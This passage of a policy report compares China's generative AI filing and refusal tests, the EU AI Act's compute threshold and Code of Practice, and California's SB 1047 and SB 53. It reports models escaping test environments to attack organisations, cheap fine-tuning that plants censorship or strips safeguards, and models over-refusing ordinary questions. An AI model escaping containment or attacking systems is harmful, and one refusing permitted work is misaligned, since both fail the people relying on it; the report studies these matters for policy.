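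Companies, universities and other organisations are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An application that calls a model already on file goes through a lighter procedure. Its provider registers with a local office instead of the national one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

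### What the assessment measures

China's cybersecurity standards committee published the details in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document lists 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic hatred to age discrimination, leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical information. The main tests are as follows.

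| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, or the provider drops the source |
| All training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| All training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
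| The model's answers, checked separately by people, by keywords and by a classifier | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The provider writes the questions itself: a bank of at least 2,000 for testing answers, and two more banks of at least 500 each for testing refusals. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. The provider can do the whole assessment in-house. If it does, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and the legal part of the assessment must sign the report.

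A national standard replaced many of these details on 1 November 2025. The standard, translated by CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), keeps the same percentages but moves most of the test methods to an appendix marked "for reference". The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers remain in the main text.

### A chatbot goes through the tests

Suppose a company samples two sources of training data. It finds unacceptable content in 8% of the posts on a web forum and in 3% of the articles in a news archive. It can't use the forum at all, including the 92% of posts that are fine. It can use the archive after filtering out the bad articles. Inspectors then check 4,000 items from the whole dataset and find problems in 120 of them, so 97% are acceptable. The software check puts the share at 98.5%, and the data pass.

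The company trains its model and asks it 1,000 test questions, but only 880 of the answers are acceptable. A keyword filter would block most of the 120 bad answers before a user saw them, but it wouldn't raise the score, because TC260-003 defines model-generated content as the model's original output, before any other processing. The company therefore trains the model further on examples of refusals, and the score rises to 940.

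The model now refuses 291 of the 300 questions that it should refuse (97%). But it refuses 27 of the 300 that it should answer (9%), above the limit of 15, and many of those 27 are about Chinese history. The company writes acceptable answers to similar questions and trains the model on them. Wrongful refusals fall to 12 (4%), and the model still refuses 288 of the 300 questions that it should refuse (96%). The company repeats the checks on answers, signs the report and files through the local office of the CAC. Specialised CAC teams also audit models, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote.

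### Tests as design targets

Because the 90% pass rate applies to raw output, a developer can't rely on an external filter and has to train the model itself to avoid forbidden content. The developer also needs filters, since TC260-003 requires providers to screen what users type. For models that run on a phone, the 2025 standard requires an on-device keyword filter that keeps safety logs and updates itself when the phone is online, so the developer can't leave the filtering to its servers. The July and November 2026 announcements listed ten on-phone services that had completed filing.

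The two refusal tests may encourage stock answers. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused everything sensitive about China would fail. A short answer in official language passes both tests. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, usually answers sensitive questions about China this way. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 gave a template-like answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in only 2.7%. It also skipped the written reasoning that it normally produces first. This pattern fits the tests well, but DeepSeek may have had other reasons to prefer official answers to refusals.

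The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. It does not require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles questions its developer did not think of.

Training a model to censor also takes few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small model from Alibaba. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little change in its scores on mathematics and science tests. But it also began to censor other political topics, and it more often answered unrelated science questions without reasoning first. A developer that wants to censor one topic without these side effects has to do more than add 30 examples.

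The clearest evidence of an effect on training data comes from the regulator. After a CAC campaign in 2025, an official report said that Baichuan, a Chinese developer, had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. The report, which Pan and Xu quote, also said that other companies had improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content. Although the CAC had an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, the report describes specific changes by named companies.

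### Public chatbot, business tool or open weights

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registered applications more than doubled in those ten months, while filed services grew by two-thirds. The lighter procedure for registration and the cost of training a model both give companies a reason to build on someone else's.

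The requirement has not stopped companies from launching products, but the totals leave out companies that gave up or are still waiting. Developers' public accounts of the delay or cost are also hard to find. The burden may be too small to mention, or companies may be reluctant to complain about a regulator whose acceptance they need.

A company can avoid filing by keeping its model for internal use. A product sold only to other businesses may also fall outside the rules, depending on whether its users count as "the public". Some companies ignore the rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits and Tree. Products can break rules in many ways, so this number does not show how many had skipped filing.

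The Measures do not mention open weights. They regulate services, so publishing a model without running a public service appears to be exempt. But under TC260-003, anyone who built a public service on another company's model had to use one filed with the CAC. A developer that wanted Chinese companies to adopt its open model therefore had a reason to file it and to train the required refusals into the weights. The 2025 standard omits this clause, although the CAC still reserves the lighter procedure for applications that use filed models.

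### Downloaded models and hosted services

R1 remains censored when people download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Naseh and colleagues believe it was the first model to do so. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity associated with Chinese government positions in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

DeepSeek's hosted service has a separate filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers used the company's API to ask R1 about 646 sensitive topics, some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Moonshot, another Chinese developer, blocked 55 of 200 requests involving claims critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could answer, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026). In the same tests, DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but 18%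 of requests critical of China.

A filter like this can disappear when people use the model through another company. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Three other Chinese models, used through intermediaries, refused nothing, though their developers' own services might have filtered the questions. The 5% limit should discourage refusals of ordinary financial questions like these, but it applies to the model, so a provider may be able to run an overcautious filter without failing the test.

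The rules evidently left DeepSeek a lot of freedom in deciding how far to train each model to censor. DeepSeek's V3, released a month before R1, censored only 13.4% of the questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected. This exaggerates the difference between V3 and R1, because they had chosen the questions for R1's reaction to them. Smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, using Alibaba's and Meta's models as a base, censored 0.3% or less.

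### Whether the rules caused the refusals

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

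The Chinese models might have learned these habits from censored Chinese text, without deliberate training. If so, they should do much better in English. Pan and Xu found that each model refused less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because Chinese developers may choose different data in both languages. State media also appear in American companies' training data (Fortune, 2026), but the American models still answered nearly all the questions.

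On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models behaved much more like the American ones, so general technical weakness can't explain most of the difference. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one based on a version released before the Measures took effect. But it came out of academic research, which may explain its lower refusal rate equally well, and one earlier model is a poor basis for a before-and-after comparison. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish cause and effect.

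A developer that must show 95% refusals on a list of forbidden topics will train its model to refuse them, and there is no obvious commercial reason for an English-language model to avoid questions about Tiananmen Square. But China's older censorship laws would have put pressure on chatbot developers even without the Measures. The evidence is therefore strong that Chinese law as a whole changed how models answer, but weaker that the filing requirement did so on its own.

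### What the research exemption protects

A Chinese laboratory can try any architecture or training method without telling the CAC, as long as it doesn't offer the result to the public. The tests for public products do not favour one architecture over another. For example, DeepSeek's work on efficiency under the chip limits did not make its models easier or harder to file.

The exemption gives less protection to choices about pretraining data. Suppose a laboratory trains a research model on the web forum from the earlier example and later wants to launch it as a chatbot. The forum exceeds the 5% limit, and the laboratory can't simply remove its influence from a finished model. It may have to repeat pretraining, which made up most of the cost of training DeepSeek's V3. A laboratory that might launch a product therefore has a reason to follow the data rules from the start, even though it can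 add refusals cheaply at the end.

The tests could also affect which safety problems companies work on. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard leaves the passage out. Better political filters help a company pass the tests and launch a product, but research on deception does not. This may have drawn money and staff toward content control, but no study seems to have measured the effect. Such a study would need to compare the research of laboratories with and without public products, before and after 2023.

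### How the 2023 draft became milder

In April 2023, the CAC published a draft that was much stricter than the final text, which came out three months later. DigiChina translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No exemption | Exempt if not offered to the public |
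| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes measures to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its accuracy | Provider takes measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Prevent repetition within three months, for example by retraining | Correct it, for example by retraining, with no deadline, and report it to the authorities |
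| Fines under the Measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, but other laws still apply |

No developer could guarantee that a language model's output would always be true, so every provider would have violated the draft. The CAC relaxed the requirements that were technically impossible or very expensive, but it kept the political restrictions and added a duty to report illegal content.

The public could comment on the draft until 10 May. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, note that companies and legal experts also discussed it publicly. The law firm Han Kun (2023) analyzed the practical difficulties the draft could cause and suggested changes. In the rule of thumb for opposition, an open attack on censorship would have had a very high L, for the same reason as with medical AI companies and the FDA, and a p close to zero. A polite comment about feasibility carries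 little risk and is more likely to succeed.

It is hard to know how much these comments influenced the final Measures. Six other government bodies issued the Measures jointly with the CAC, including those responsible for economic planning, science and industry. They had their own reasons to protect a new industry and could have demanded most of the changes without hearing from companies.

Companies also help write the tests they later take. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Baichuan helped draft TC260-003, and DeepSeek joined Baidu and Alibaba Cloud in drafting the 2025 standard. Besides moving test methods to the appendix, the new standard dropped a requirement to assess the supply of chips and a ban on training with information that China blocks online. It also lets providers decide how many forbidden requests a user can make before losing access, where TC260-003 had set the limit at three in a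 row or five in a day. The companies had an obvious interest in these changes, but state laboratories, universities and the police ministry's research institute were also listed as drafters.

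## The European Union's compute threshold and Code of Practice

The European Union (EU) bases an AI developer's heaviest duties on how much computation it used in training, whereas China's chatbot rules depend mainly on whether the public can use the chatbot. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10 trillion trillion operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. None of these duties forbids a line of research, and they are small requirements for the companies that build frontier models, though perhaps not for a start-up.

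### Two tiers of duty

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's executive body interprets the Act.

| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | More than 10²³ FLOP, and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission |
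| Duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | All of those, plus evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

The lower figure is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and it is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather does not count as general-purpose, so its developer has none of these duties. This makes narrow models slightly cheaper to sell than general ones, which some people who worry about advanced AI would welcome. But the lower tier's duties are mostly paperwork, and few companies would give up the wider market for a general model to avoid them.

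### How to count training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold of 10²⁵, while training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took nearly four times the threshold.

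A developer can also calculate its compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 5,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, so the 8-bit numbers that saved DeepSeek time would not lower its total.

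For the 10²⁵ threshold, the developer adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes compute used for pretraining, later training and generating private synthetic data (text that another model wrote for use in training), including data the developer later discarded. The developer can leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and publicly accessible synthetic data.

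These exclusions could affect technical choices. Suppose a company uses 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 0.5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 0.8 × 10²⁴ to generate private examples. The total is 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. If the company publishes the examples, a literal reading of the guidelines lets it exclude the compute used to generate them, and the total falls to 9.5 × 10²⁴.

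The developer can also leave out the compute that trained a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. A company could train a very large model, keep it off the market and sell only a small model distilled from it. Developers already distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so it would be hard to tell whether the rule had encouraged the practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, warns that every such definition rewards designs that comply technically but evade the purpose of the count.

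### What happens at the line

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies allocate chips to a large training run in advance, so they will often know before the run starts that it will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers are usually certain of this one to three weeks before the final pretraining begins.

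A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting compute after pretraining, because the European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model. If the model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP later received 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, it would cross the threshold.

A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones and so carries no systemic risk. The developer must provide the evidence, cannot cite its safeguards as evidence, and must meet its duties while the Commission decides. This argument should become easier to make for a model just over the threshold as the most advanced models improve. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.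 Staying under the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee an exemption, so developers have less reason to train a weaker model to avoid the duties.

The Act's timetable also gives developers a reason to improve old models instead of pretraining new ones. A model on the European market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and so do later versions that its developer builds from the same pretraining run. But frontier developers compete too fiercely for many of them to postpone a better model just to delay some reporting.

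### Firms that adapt someone else's model

A firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to become a provider.

If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it has to use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in the example would therefore become a provider, with new duties, only if it didn't know and couldn't estimate the original compute. This gives firms a reason to choose large models whose developers publish their training compute.

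A firm that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and data, but if the original model has systemic risk, the firm takes on the full set of safety duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, when the Commission was drafting the guidelines, its AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger those duties.

For now, the Act's duties for AI models fall almost entirely on the original developers. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a minimum safety requirement on the developer never makes the final product less safe, so this part of the Act should avoid the backfiring they describe.

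The one-third test can miss large changes in a model's behaviour, because these can take very little training. Adding 30 examples was enough to make one of Alibaba's models censor questions about Taiwan. A firm that removed a model's safeguards with similarly little training would use far less than a third of the model's training compute. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could still treat the firm as a provider, but the firm would have had little warning.

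### What open-source developers can skip

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use, do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't need to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about either.

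The exemption depends on the terms of release. A developer loses it by limiting the model to research, charging for commercial use, or requiring large companies to obtain a separate licence. A developer also loses it by offering the model only on its own website and requiring users to pay or see advertisements. It can still sell optional support or a premium version without losing the exemption.

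Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, a term the guidelines do not allow for exempt models. Meta introduced the term in 2023, before the Act was final, and kept it for Llama 4 three months before the guidelines came out, so it is weak evidence of how developers have responded to the guidelines. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Meta would not gain it by removing the term from the licence of its largest Llama 3.1 model. A start-up with a small model could avoid some documentation by using a free licence.

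### Whether developers stay below the line

French firms bunched just below 50 employees, and models might similarly bunch just below 10²⁵ FLOP. The incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest for developers whose plans only slightly exceed it, so avoidance is most likely among mid-sized developers. A developer planning to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens could get below the threshold by using 11% less data, and the model would probably be only a little worse. A frontier developer planning to use 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give up more than nine-tenths of its compute, and the savings on compliance could hardly justify that.

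It is unclear whether any developer has deliberately kept a model below the threshold. No company seems to have said so publicly, though it would have little reason to, and public data are too rough to show it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. When a developer doesn't reveal enough about a model's size, data or hardware, Epoch AI may have to estimate the model's compute from test scores. A model kept at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily be estimated at more than 10²⁵. Even developers' own reports to the Commission may be off by up to 30%.

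Companies have withheld some models from Europe, but the best-known case was not about compute. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its models that handle both images and text in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with regulators at the time was over training on Europeans' personal data. Llama 4's terms of use still denied EU-based companies the right to use its image-handling models.

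Under the AI Act, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company still sells a product there that contains the model, that company becomes the provider. This could move duties from a developer to a specialist, as in the harmful cases in Laufer and colleagues' game. But the developer would have to give up its own EU sales, and the specialist might be breaking the licence.

### How many models will cross the threshold

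A fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips become cheaper and developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

The forecast starts with the total computing used for AI. One source suggested that this was growing 3.4-fold a year, and another 6.3-fold. The forecast gives the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. It then assumes that 40% of this computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

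Next, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received about 90% of the compute, those in the next band about 9%, and so on. They assumed this pattern would continue and that the largest model would usually take between 5% and 50% of each year's total. Their program then drew models at random from each band until it had used up the compute. They ran it 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares.

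| By the end of | Median forecast above 10²⁵ FLOP | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 18–27 |
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their predicted intervals. This test provides limited support because they had used data from the same years to set up the method, and only four AI models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by then.

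The Commission may have to supervise more or fewer models than forecast. The forecast includes models that nobody offers in Europe and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose, but it misses obscure models because it relies on a database of notable ones. The Commission would also have fewer models to supervise if developers kept training compute just below the threshold or withheld large models from Europe.

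### Whether to raise the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens more models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

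Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California uses, and reviewing it twice a year. They think the threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The current, lower threshold also catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and the Commission can evaluate only a limited number. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If the median forecast for the end of 2026 is right, there will be about two models above the current threshold for each staff member.

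A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem for long. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest model. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would catch 14 to 16 new models every year. But a developer just above the threshold could then escape the duties by waiting for a rival to train a larger model, which would be hard to defend if the risk had not changed.

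There is also a case for lowering the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Pinsent Masons suggests that a lower threshold would reflect the impact of DeepSeek, whose V3 model was well under the current one. Whether to raise or lower it depends partly on its purpose. The threshold should rise if the Commission wants to examine the newest and most powerful models, but if it wants to catch every model that could, say, help with a serious cyberattack, the threshold should fall until society has better defences.

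### Compute as a filter and as a measure of risk

The best argument for counting compute is practical. A developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. An outsider may be able to check the figure with a cloud provider without seeing the model. A company that cuts compute to avoid the rule generally gets a weaker model, so it gains less by doing so.

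Compute is much worse as a measure of risk. It doesn't measure what a model can do, who can use it or how well its safeguards work. Better data can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute, and so can letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, argues that the threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another, and may soon be a poor indicator of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that badly designed rules could miss real risks or overwhelm regulators with models to examine. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in where the threshold is set.

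These objections are less serious if the threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. The Commission can exempt a harmless model above the threshold from the duties and designate a dangerous one below it. Doing so takes staff and information, and a regulator that lacks both will rely on the threshold alone. I think there is a good case for using compute as a first filter, but it gets weaker as developers find more ways to improve models without adding to the compute that counts toward the threshold.

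### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out what developers must achieve but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is mainly for models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the European Commission will focus on checking that it does. The Commission may also reduce the signatory's fines. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own methods meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code line by line, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code works a little like the subsidies Arbel proposes, except that the reward is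 less trouble with the regulator rather than money.

Companies that had signed the Code by early August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

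Both companies objected to legal commitments more than to the cost of tests. They seem to have been concerned about F in the rule of thumb for opposition, the later costs that a commitment could bring. For example, a copyright commitment about which web pages to collect could affect a company's training data for years and help anyone who sued it. Refusing was also easy for Meta, which did not have to defeat the Code or leave Europe because it could choose another way to show that it complied with the law.

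A technical consequence is much harder to find. There is no clear evidence that refusing to sign the Code changed how Meta trained its models, and Meta's duties under the Act remained the same. xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025, but it had released a draft in February, before the Code was final. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also published safety frameworks before they signed. The Code may have made these existing practices harder to abandon.

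### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and order a company to reduce risks or remove a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, even if the duty it ignored would have been cheap to meet.

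The EU's rules faced their first serious test after incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It later asked for more details, including where in the EU the incidents had effects and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

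On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. After four months with enforcement powers, the Commission has therefore questioned two of the largest developers but opened no formal case against either. The companies' answers may describe changes to their testing, but these would be hard to attribute to the Act, since the incidents gave both companies plenty of reason to improve security anyway.

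In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run, and developers must assess systemic risks throughout it, including before release. The guidelines also list serious cyberattacks related to a model among the incidents that developers must report. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

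The answer could affect how companies develop models. If testing is exempt, a developer can avoid the Act's duties for longer by keeping a powerful model in-house, much as a Chinese laboratory can avoid filing by not offering its model to the public. If testing is covered, the developer has a legal reason to build secure test environments before giving a model tools it could use in an attack.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to develop its own ability to check companies' compute figures and evaluation results. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring companies to calculate compute in two ways, from the model's size and data and from the hardware, and investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute reported. Without such checks, a developer near the threshold may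 find it easier to adjust its compute estimate than to change how it trains the model.

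## California's frontier AI bills: one vetoed, one accepted

Europe's Code of Practice was a single text, so it is hard to tell which parts deterred Meta and xAI. California offers a better comparison because state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills there to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, after most large developers opposed it. A year later he signed the second, SB 53, which met much less resistance and had Anthropic's endorsement.

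### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and more than $100 million to train (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft, and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

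An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A new state board would have set standards for the auditors and updated the definition of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules if its model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the compute used for training, or up to 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat offence. A court could also have awarded damages.

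SB 1047 was more than a small requirement because it would have banned some releases and imposed large penalties. SB 53 kept the aim but removed the ban and penalties that large, so comparing the two shows how developers react when a demanding bill is reduced mostly to reporting requirements.

### The fight over the first bill

Wiener softened SB 1047 repeatedly during 2024. The amended bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. Wiener dropped a proposed enforcement agency and the threat of perjury charges for lying to it. He also removed the attorney general's proposed power to seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat. A firm that spent less than $10 million adapting a covered model would not have become responsible for it. The original developer would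 have remained responsible for these cheaply modified copies, which worried companies that release open weights, because they can't control what other people do with a downloaded model.

Anthropic had asked for many of these changes and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Meta argued that it would discourage open releases. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

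Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports that other critics objected to the bill's fixed compute threshold for much the same reasons that critics objected to the EU's threshold.

Newsom made a similar objection in his veto message, saying that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. In announcing the veto, he also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Governor of California, 2024). He nevertheless agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and appointed a group of experts to recommend an evidence-based policy.

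### What SB 53 requires

The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risk and outsiders get the means to check. It favoured incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report and then narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the late weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The middle column of the table shows the bill after changes the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in July.

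| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | Release banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
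| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer says whether it has it | No rule |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Part of the safety duties | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, 30% for repeat offences, plus damages | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

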